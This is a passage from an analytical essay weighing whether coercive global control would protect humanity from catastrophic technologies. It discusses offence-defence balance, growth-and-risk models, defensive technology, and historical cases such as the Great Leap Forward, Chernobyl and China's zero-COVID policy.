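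He first thought that the laws of physics determined whether such recipes exist, but later decided this was too simple. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on which immune systems it meets. Fire is much less dangerous in a city that has fire-resistant materials, hydrants and a fire brigade.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, given its technologies, ideas and institutions, rather than whether it is vulnerable. On his account, the great powers could cause mayhem in 1900 but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, smaller actors could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

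This is a better question than Bostrom's because people can act on the answer, though it is no more comforting. Nielsen considers it very likely that a superintelligent AI would find recipes for ruin. He bases this on intuition, which he says varies with a person's training, since physicists, unlike economists, are used to nature surprising them.

### How the balance shifts

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy and cheap it is to do harm compared with preventing or limiting it. The idea comes from military studies, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several ways of measuring it, including how strongly states are tempted to attack, how much each side spends and how much damage attacks do. These measures can give different results. Fire overwhelmingly favours the attacker if we compare spending, because a match costs almost nothing and fire protection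 is very expensive, but not if we measure damage, because fires now seldom destroy whole cities.

The same paper suggests that asking which side the balance favours is not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a security engineer, but the argument about coercive control depends on where the balance lies as well as which way it moves.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more. In computer security, extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high, according to the summary of their result in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

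A toy example shows why. An attacker and a defender search separately for the ten flaws in a program. Each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs whatever she finds. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw that she missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
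| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Early on, more searching mostly turns up flaws that nobody has repaired, but later the defender has already fixed nearly all of them. The defender's eventual advantage depends on a fixed stock of flaws, whereas real programmers keep adding new ones. It also depends on both sides searching equally hard. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender 10%, a break-in is practically certain.

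*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation among military cases, with missiles probably favouring the attacker as investment grows. If interceptors stop 90% of missiles, one missile in an attack of ten gets through and destroys a city. If both arsenals grow a hundredfold, 100 missiles get through, but the defender has no more cities than before.

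### Does faster growth lower the risk?

Economists have put the same question to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the *hazard rate*, written δ, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. Adding it up over the whole future gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

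S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt.

If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, the cumulative risk can be rewritten as a sum over levels instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Here Ȧ is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there, and faster progress shortens that time at every level.

Suppose technology passes through three stages of 50 years each, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, then 0.5%, then 0.1%, and no risk after that. The yearly risks add up to X = 0.35, which gives a 70% chance of survival. If society moves through the stages twice as fast, X halves and the chance of survival rises to 84%. People living through the change would see the dangerous middle stage arrive 25 years early, and might well conclude that progress was putting them in more danger. But if society stops at the middle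 stage for good, its chance of lasting another thousand years is under 1%.

So faster growth lowers total risk if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for X to be finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration.

This leaves open why the hazard rate should fall at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with a policy choice, x, the share of potential output that society consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by forgoing risky production. Consumption is then A times x, and the hazard rate is

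δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology always raises the danger, and sacrifice lowers it. What makes the model hopeful is the assumption that β is larger than α, so that sacrifice works better than technology harms. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and society cuts the share it consumes from 100% to 60%, the hazard rate falls by 28% while consumption still rises by 20%. Repeat this at every doubling and the total risk stays finite.

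A rich society would want to make this trade, because people who already have plenty gain less from an extra luxury and have more to lose by dying. Risk then rises at first and falls later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. This happens even if their planner doesn't care about the distant future, as long as the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also finds that in standard economic models, societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer, and that these models seem consistent with the data.

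However, the sacrifice gets very large. After ten doublings in the example, people consume six times as much as they did at the start, but that is only 0.6% of what they could consume, because the rest is spent on safety.

### What the result depends on

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model without policy covers only an acceleration of everything at once. If safety measures improve on their own fixed schedule and only the dangerous technologies speed up, the result can reverse. In one version of their counter-example, the acceleration raises the cumulative risk from 2, which gives a 14% chance of survival, to infinity, which gives no chance.

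The model also treats danger as coming from *having* a technology, but some danger comes from *developing* it, for instance in an experiment at a frontier virology laboratory. In a presentation of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this transition risk and make the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well, through a factor Ȧ^ζ. At ζ = 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, so speed makes no difference apart from any effect on policy. Above 1, experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, and the overall effect of acceleration becomes ambiguous. The basic result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the main danger lies in building advanced AI too hastily.

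Of the model's assumptions, the single planner bears most on coercive control. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version for treating consumption as the source of risk and for assuming that society behaves optimally (objections summarised in Harris 2023). The newer version addresses the first objection by tying risk to technology instead, but somebody still has to choose the right policy. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Assuming a single planner who sets safety policy for all of humanity leaves out the coordination problem that Bostrom wanted global governance to solve. The model shows what a well-coordinated world would do with its wealth, but it doesn't show that rivals will do the same.

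*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses other formulas. In one, the hazard rate rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth raises it by the same amount each year. In another, the hazard rate has an upper limit. Nobody has the data to choose between these formulas. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more modest claim in the abstract of a newer version of their paper, where they say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This implies that growth above a certain rate increases risk.

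### Antidotes and delays

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, uses Bostrom's urn metaphor to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that a later invention can disarm a black ball. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment, for example, would give the protection against bioterrorism that a police state is supposed to give. If every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, having more people draw from the urn at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or with it. If the antidote comes later, faster drawing shortens the time people are exposed.

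His argument holds only if every danger has an antidote and society survives the window. A ten-year window is hardly better than a twenty-year one if a weapon could destroy civilization within weeks.

It also assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody discovers it. Nielsen does not mention Tabarrok, but he points out that society often defends itself through coordinated responses that move "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". Moderna, for example, settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but Britain gave the first dose of any fully tested vaccine only in December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

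If an antidote takes 20 years to invent and 10 to deploy, doubling the speed of science shortens the wait for protection only from 30 years to 20, because deployment takes just as long. Tabarrok can fairly reply that 20 years is still better than 30. But dangerous inventions would also arrive twice as fast, and the same regulators, factories and health services would have to deal with more of them at once, which could slow deployment enough to cancel the gain.

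### Speeding up the protective half

A more promising idea is to speed up some technologies more than others. Bostrom proposed this principle, called differential technological development, in 2002. It makes sense even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can, because the order still matters. A world that gets good outbreak detection before cheap pathogen design is safer than one that gets them the other way round.

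Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned this into a political programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. His examples of protective technology fall into four domains. The last column of the table gives the main difficulty in each.

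| Domain | Protection | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and war | Local energy and food production, communications that keep working when networks fail | Little help against nuclear weapons |
| Biology | Cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines | Somebody has to install much of it before the outbreak |
| Computers | Software with proofs of correctness, cryptography that confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it | Old, weak systems stay in use |
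| Information | Fact-checks written by crowds of users, prediction markets | People disagree about who is attacking whom |

Buterin thinks protection saves lives and also makes freer government easier. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, and it developed unusually local and liberal institutions. One country is weak evidence, and many mountainous places have had brutal governments.

His experience with online funding supports the idea better. He helped design a system in which many small donors decide which projects receive money. When some of the money went to people whom others thought harmful, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share. Many people hated the proposal. He concluded that decentralized groups are good at rewarding and bad at punishing, which is why they tend to hand punishment to a central board. An air filter protects against a terrorist, a careless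 laboratory and an ordinary cold without anyone having to work out who is to blame or punish them, so nobody needs to keep files on the people who breathe the air.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen calls the programme "a terrific vision" but doubts that anyone can sort technologies neatly into defensive and offensive. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, even though the vaccine is not a weapon. In his later essay he goes further and argues that any deep understanding of nature serves both defence and attack. Gene therapy, for example, needs viruses that evade the immune system, and anyone who learns to control that property to treat patients has also learned to control it for attack. This objection applies to tools for designing organisms, but much less to air filters and masks.

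### Who pays for the fire code?

Nielsen's model for protection is fire safety. Societies protect themselves from fire with safer materials, building codes, alarms, inspectors and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. Nielsen says the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, but his source estimates the total cost of fire, so the figure includes damage. It was a little under 2% of the economy, about twice the share that Bostrom thinks his panopticon would cost.

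Protecting every building against germs as thoroughly as a high-containment laboratory would be very expensive. Nielsen repeats an observation, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, that such laboratory space costs roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of San Francisco property prices. He does not propose building it for everyone, but at that price a 100-square-foot room for every American would cost about $34 trillion, somewhat more than the country produces in a year. Rooms for the whole world would cost about seven years of global output. Affordable protection for everyone would have to rely on much simpler things, such as ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps.

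Even cheap protection needs someone to pay for it. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when an accident hurts the customer quickly and visibly. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with polluted air. Much protection against catastrophe is a *public good*, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. An office that cleans its air protects its own staff and everyone they would have infected, but those other people don't pay for the cleaning.

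Nielsen thinks Buterin leaves this problem unsolved. He notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and says the world might have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He suggests taxing technologies that endanger others, including a possible "AI danger tax", but admits that someone still has to work out how to charge now for harm that may come later.

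The older answer is to make people pay for defence. Inspectors enforce the fire code even though many people dislike it, so a defensive programme modelled on the code would involve plenty of coercion. But it would not be coercive control as long as voters could change the rules and inspectors checked the exits rather than monitoring everyone's conversations.

### Biology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attack, and warns that AI may increase that advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that even an excellent protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

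Safeguards on the tools look fragile. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes released openly in 2025, trained it without viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The model performs very badly when people ask it for human viruses, but Nielsen considers it nearly certain that others could undo the precaution with further training, and the developers warned that this might be possible.

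One experiment has tested whether AI lets untrained people do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempted the same virology tasks. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

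This result is reassuring for anyone who feared that a chatbot could already replace training, but so few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other, that the trial could not rule out that AI doubles the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The trial also involved novices, whereas a trained biologist with bad intentions would start with more knowledge and skill.

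Defenders can stop an epidemic without preventing every infection, which makes their task easier than the one in Bostrom's arithmetic of interception. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent a little over two thirds of transmissions make the outbreak shrink. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each patient would otherwise infect about 15 others, the threshold is roughly 93%. Both thresholds are demanding, but much less so than the 99.987% interception rate that a police force would need in the example of eight plots a year. Masks, filters and vaccines can together prevent enough transmissions even if each is imperfect. People would still die before the outbreak shrank, and the calculation assumes that enough of the equipment is already in place.

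### Cyber attack

Defence looks more promising in computer security, at least in principle, because a company can repair a flaw once and copy the repair to millions of machines. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws on their own. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. If tools like these spread, the bottom rows of the flaw-finding table start to look attainable.

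Attackers can use such tools too. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* identifies a weak point in the optimistic theory: its assumption that companies will invest in defence. The leading technology firms do, and some have begun paying for speculative AI defences. The paper focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which lag behind and could face attackers with the newest tools while their own defences stay the same. This is the lopsided case in the toy example, where the attacker finds nearly everything and the defender very little. More frontier research would do little for these organisations, but self-updating software, liability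 rules and public money would help.

### Where defence cannot suffice

Defence can do little against some dangers. Nuclear arsenals can grow faster than missile shields, and a shield that worked could tempt its owner to strike first. When millions of people each add a little harm, as with carbon emissions, defences such as sea walls can limit the damage for a while, but eventually people have to stop adding to it.

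Defenders often rely on having better technology than their attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that this advantage shrinks as a field approaches a performance ceiling, because everyone else eventually catches up. The outcome then depends on whether attack or defence is inherently easier.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of decentralized defence, would accept a central means of slowing the most advanced AI as a last resort. His follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), proposes legal liability for AI's harms and, if that proved too weak, special hardware that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies.

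A true recipe for ruin would be even harder to defend against. If anybody could follow it and nothing could limit the damage, filters and software repairs would not help. Nielsen suspects that the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is never to learn it. Somebody would then have to steer researchers away from an area of science without telling them what they might find there, which Szilard failed to do in Bostrom's story.

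## Would an order built on coercion keep people safe?

Where no filter or vaccine would help, Bostrom's remaining remedy is a power strong enough to stop every attempt to cause a catastrophe. Most objections to such a power concern the freedom people would lose under it. But it could also fail to prevent a catastrophe, and then people would have given up their freedom without being kept safe.

### What rulers protect first

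Maxwell Tabarrok objects that a government with the power to reduce a risk may not want to use it. Any national government could tax carbon emissions, for example, but most don't, and many subsidise fossil fuels instead.

A world government would also have to stay in power to protect anyone. Tabarrok expects it to suppress harmless inventions along with dangerous ones, since new industries create rich people who want a share of power, as merchants and manufacturers did in feudal Europe. It would also want the best weapons for itself, and Bostrom's sketch gives it AI surveillance and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. It would then have strong reasons to develop the dangerous technology it was responsible for holding back. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the militaries, large technology firms and powerful states that create the main hazards today often control the surveillance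 as well.

This argument can be taken too far, because a dictator also has reasons to keep people safe. He can catch a plague too, and if he expects to rule for life, he has a longer horizon than a president with two years left. The economist Mancur Olson compared such rulers to bandits who settle in one place and so have reason to protect the people they rob. A ruler's interests therefore conflict with safety mainly where a precaution threatens his own position. He may want to prevent pandemics and still hide a leak from a state laboratory, keep inspectors out of his ministries, or refuse to give up a weapon that his generals want. The Soviet leaders, for instance, signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly kept making them.

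### One centre or many?

Even Bostrom calls a world government a single point of failure, but whether one government is more dangerous than many depends on the kind of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has an independent 10% chance per century of making a ruinous mistake.

| Kind of danger | One world government | Ten governments |
|---|---|---|
| One government's mistake ruins everybody | 10% | 65% |
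| Humanity is ruined only if every government makes the mistake | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Bostrom's easily made pathogen belongs in the first row. One careless country is enough to cause a catastrophe, so having fewer governments means fewer chances to fail. Tyranny and disastrous economic policy belong in the second row, because other countries can carry on, take in refugees and show that an alternative works. A world government therefore gives up a great deal of protection against the second kind of mistake to gain some against the first. The actual loss is smaller than the table suggests, since real governments copy each other's mistakes.

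Immanuel Kant considered this trade in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought reason favoured a world republic but states would refuse to join one, so he proposed a league of free states instead. He preferred even a world of quarrelling states to a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs the rest. He argued that laws weaken as the territory they govern grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally fall into anarchy.

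Kant expected anarchy because a distant ruler could not enforce his laws. That part of his warning is less convincing now that a government with cameras and drones can enforce its laws anywhere. His prediction of despotism doesn't depend on distance, and better enforcement makes it more plausible.

### Bad news

A ruler who punishes failure teaches his officials to hide it. He may know that some of their reports are too optimistic, but he can't tell which. Surveillance would only partly solve this. Bostrom's freedom tags would show him what ordinary people were physically doing, but if the monitoring stations began to fail, he would probably depend on the officers who ran them to tell him, and they would have the same reason to hide it.

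China's Great Leap Forward is the deadliest example. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged the country's farms into vast communes, and local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain that year, when the true figure was about 200 million. It then based its share on the inflated figure and went on exporting grain. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a purge that made honest reporting even more dangerous. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

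In *Insurance Against Famine*, the economist Amartya Sen (1998) claimed that no democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. Famines are fairly cheap to prevent. Newspapers report the hunger, opposition parties blame the government, and a government that wants to win the next election sends food. India had famines until the end of British rule, including the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, but has had no major one since independence. Independence alone does not explain this, Sen argues, because China also governed itself and still had a major famine (extract from a book on Sen, ThePrint).

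Mao came to a similar view of the mechanism, though he did not propose elections. In 1962 he told a meeting of 7,000 officials that without democracy the leaders would not understand what was happening below them.

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen's claim with the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. Officially, at most a few thousand people starved, so whether Bihar is a counterexample depends on what counts as a major famine. Critics also cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which held competitive elections. Sen's claim probably holds as a strong tendency, though not as a law.

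Sen's mechanism also protects people from fewer dangers than it seems to. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. Indian voters and newspapers responded to sudden starvation but tolerated slow malnutrition. A weapon that nobody has built yet is even less visible than malnutrition, so the mechanism offers limited reassurance about existential risk.

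The Chernobyl disaster shows the same fear of bad news in a technical system. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had revealed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The operators' instructions at Chernobyl did not mention this. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Meanwhile, children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas. The milk had caused many of these cancers, though few of the patients had died.

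Democracies hide bad news too. In 2008, engineers at the Japanese power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima plant, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO did not give the regulator this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami struck the plant. But Japan's parliament then appointed an independent commission, which publicly blamed the company, the regulator and the government.

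Some authoritarian governments have also found partial ways round the problem. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of officials online and mostly deleted posts that might lead to street protests. The leadership can learn about a corrupt mayor from such criticism, but it is unlikely to learn as much about its own mistakes.

### Emergencies without an end

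Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the institutions that would catch a government's mistakes. Political scientists call it *securitisation* when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and persuades others that it justifies suspending the normal rules. Hobson and Corry worry about what happens when the threat is to humanity as a whole. They are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2020 proposed a policy framework called "existential security". Other writers use that term for a condition in which risk is low and stays low.

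In Hobson and Corry's account, a threat is direct and looming, while a risk is a set of conditions under which harm might one day arise. An emergency can end when an enemy surrenders, but emergency powers against risk have no natural end, because nobody can announce that all the conditions for a future plague have gone. Humanity also has no agreed spokesman, and whoever claims to speak for it gets to choose the measures. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite" working within today's hierarchy of states.

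Cremer and Kemp's short commentary gives some examples of a danger but doesn't measure how often it occurs. They call it the "Stomp Reflex" when governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American president's power to launch nuclear weapons on his own authority. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because badly run countries might both write more emergency powers into law and handle disasters worse.

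Cremer and Kemp think the study of existential risk is especially easy to misuse. If the future could contain an astronomical number of happy lives, almost any measure that slightly improves the odds of reaching it can look justified. They compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx, though they don't accuse most researchers of wanting such misuse.

The American cases give mixed support. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk, Congress voted to end the programme, the kind of correction that an order by consent is supposed to make possible. But some eighty years after the first atomic bomb, the president can still start a nuclear war alone.

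### Covid-19 in 177 countries

Historical cases are easy to pick selectively, but the Covid-19 pandemic allows a broader comparison because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infections in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted the rates for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, season, income and population density, then tested 28 measures of health care, government and society, one at a time, to see which were associated with fewer infections.

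Neither electoral democracy nor official indices of pandemic preparedness made a significant difference to how many infections countries had. Countries had fewer infections where more people said that most others can be trusted, where people had more confidence in the government, and where there was less corruption. If these links are causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

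Bollyky and colleagues stress that their study was not designed to show causes. Corruption and inequality are correlated with low trust, and testing one measure at a time cannot separate their effects. Trust also had no significant link with the share of infected people who died.

The result counts against the view that people take precautions because they are forced to, but it doesn't show that consent works better, because trust is not the same as consent. In the World Values Survey of 2018, more than nine in ten Chinese respondents said they had confidence in their government, and over 60% said that most people can be trusted. Some may have answered cautiously, but people may still trust a government they cannot remove.

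Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, compared over 108 countries and found no clear advantage for autocracies in COVID-19 deaths after allowing for how openly governments publish data. Several early studies had found that more democratic countries had milder restrictions and more reported deaths per head, but governments that control the press can undercount deaths.

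*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared official Covid deaths with *excess deaths*, which are deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. It used fairly reliable figures from 93 countries. Other things being equal, the most autocratic countries left about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people out of their official Covid figures each month than the most democratic ones did. In a country of 50 million, that difference is more than 6,000 deaths a month.

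The undercount also appeared when they added 65 countries whose death figures came partly from statistical models. Their evidence that democracies had fewer excess deaths was weaker and no longer significant in the larger group. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found markedly fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries in 2020, but only 10 of its 80 countries were authoritarian. Together, these studies remove the apparent advantage of autocracy without establishing a reliable advantage for democracy.

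### China's long success and sudden failure

China offers the strongest case for coercive control, which averages can hide. From January 2020 to December 2022, its "zero-COVID" policy combined mass testing, compulsory isolation and the closure of whole cities. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by September 2021 the virus had infected about 1 in every 1,000 people there, compared with 433 in every 1,000 worldwide.

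The government abandoned the policy on 7 December 2022, and within about six weeks roughly nine people in ten caught the virus. Officials confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals. In *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the independent estimates and found national totals of 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths. Every study behind those totals had a high risk of bias, because researchers without access to the national death records had to rely on obituaries, web searches or surveys. The two studies that used official registers covered only parts of Shanghai. In one town of 66,703 people, 317 died in two months, when about 125 would have been normal.

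The policy still saved many lives. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses web searches about mourning and funerals to estimate that deaths during the 35 months of zero-COVID were about 1.48 million below normal. Roughly 713,000 excess deaths followed, leaving 767,000 fewer deaths than normal overall. This may understate the lives saved, because it compares China with ordinary years instead of with an uncontrolled epidemic. The United States reported about 1.1 million Covid deaths by the end of 2022. At the same rate per person, China would have lost about 4.6 million people, more than double the highest national estimate in the review.

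The deadly ending was partly avoidable. China had given a billion people a full course of its own vaccines by September 2021, but these worked less well against the later Omicron variant, and the government did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens on the mainland. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster by November 2022. In May 2022, researchers had projected 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked and advised on how to reopen safely. Because the leaders had this warning in time, the failure fits the argument about rulers' incentives better than the argument about information. They may also have had little choice by December, since Omicron was already spreading despite the controls.

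New Zealand achieved a similar result by consent. It closed its border and enforced strict lockdowns, and voters re-elected the government during this period. It began reopening its border in stages only after about nine in ten people aged 12 and over had been vaccinated. Its total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to normal. China could not simply have copied a rich island country of five million people, but New Zealand shows that a government can impose strict and unpleasant precautions even when voters can remove it.

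### What democracies have done

Cremer and Kemp think democracy works as a fail-safe because voters won't accept policies that could kill a large share of them. They point out that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have asked for stronger measures than governments had adopted.

The history of nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with this. A democracy built the first atomic bombs and is still the only state to have used them in war. Roosevelt's government spent about $2 billion on the project while most members of Congress knew nothing about it. A defender of democracy can reply that voters never had the chance to refuse, but any sufficiently powerful weapon is likely to be kept secret in this way. And in polls from August 1945, a large majority of Americans approved of the bombings.

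Democratic governments often act late as well, since a precaution costs money before the next election and may not be needed until long after it. Governments with central control can act faster. When Hurricane Ivan approached Cuba in 2004, the government evacuated nearly two million people and reported no deaths. Hurricane Katrina killed well over a thousand people in the United States the following year, though the authorities in New Orleans had ordered everyone to leave. Cuba's success depended on local volunteers and regular drills as well as orders, but an elected mayor would struggle to make a whole city practise every year.

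Coercive states can therefore be very good at carrying out a precaution when their leaders have chosen the right one and the danger is obvious to everyone, but they are much worse at discovering that their leaders have chosen badly.

### A government with no neighbours

All the states in these comparisons existed alongside others. Swedish engineers detected Chernobyl's radiation, American wheat helped to feed Bihar, and from 1961 China bought grain from Canada and Australia to relieve its own famine. A world government would have no other country to reveal its accidents or supply food when its mistakes caused shortages. The record of individual states may therefore make coercive control look safer than it would be on a global scale.

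The bias could also run the other way. Mao launched the Great Leap partly to overtake Britain in steel production, and an arms race made the Soviet nuclear industry secretive. A government without rivals would have less reason to rush or to hide its weaknesses, though it would still have its own subjects and ambitious officials to fear. Data on existing states can't settle which effect is larger, because none of them has ruled the whole world.

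The dangers differ too. Covid-19 killed about 3 or 4 of every 1,000 people it infected. If a disease killed half of them, people might isolate themselves without orders, or they might flee and spread it, and we can't tell which from the study of 177 countries. Governments also had months to correct their early mistakes with Covid-19, but they would have no chance to do so if a single use of a weapon destroyed civilization.

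Much would depend on how far the world government's power reached. If it replaced every other government and its farm ministry announced a record harvest, no one would have independent figures to check the claim against. An agency that policed only the most dangerous technologies could leave countries with their own newspapers, laboratories and statistics, which would provide an outside check as long as the agency could not silence them.

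## Could a coercive order be undone once the danger had passed?

The strongest case for coercive control is that people may need it only for a while. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the danger begins when somebody discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons. It ends when protective technology can limit the damage at a reasonable cost, or when people lose the ability to make the weapons. A society could accept emergency rule until then and afterwards go back to governing itself. A few decades of curfews and cameras might be worth accepting if they allowed humanity to survive for millions of years.

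Whether strict control is worth accepting depends on the chance of getting freedom back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dangerous period carries a 20% risk of extinction if people stay free and a 5% risk under strict control. Staying free gives an 80% chance of ending the period alive and free. Under control, that chance is 95% multiplied by the chance that the rulers then hand back power. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, control is better only when the chance of the rulers handing back power is above 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. If the extinction risk without control were 50%, the threshold would fall to about 53%.

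The bargain also assumes the danger will end. Bostrom says protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may be impossible. The world would then be permanently vulnerable, so it would always have a reason to keep the emergency measures in place.

### Surveillance on standby

Bostrom's idea is to build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, which is meant to protect people without making them live under constant surveillance. In ordinary times the cameras would be in place, but hardly anyone would be watching.

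He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials switched on only with a warrant. Officials might follow the law strictly for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and very dangerous if malicious, panicked or overconfident people took control of it.

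Bostrom has two replies. The first is that designers could build the system to run only when several independent bodies give permission. This works only while the bodies stay independent, because a president who appoints all their heads controls every permission. The second is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise throw together in a crisis. This is a good reply if a crisis is likely.

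Surveillance has outgrown its purpose before, on a small scale. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 to help with conscription, rationing and security. It kept them after the war, and the police routinely asked for them. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The appeal judges upheld his conviction but criticised the routine demands, and a new government abolished the cards in February 1952, almost seven years after the war in Europe ended.

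In 2020 a Singaporean minister said the government would use data from its Covid-19 tracing system only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could also obtain the data, and had already done so in a murder inquiry. After public criticism, parliament allowed the police to obtain the data only when investigating serious crimes.

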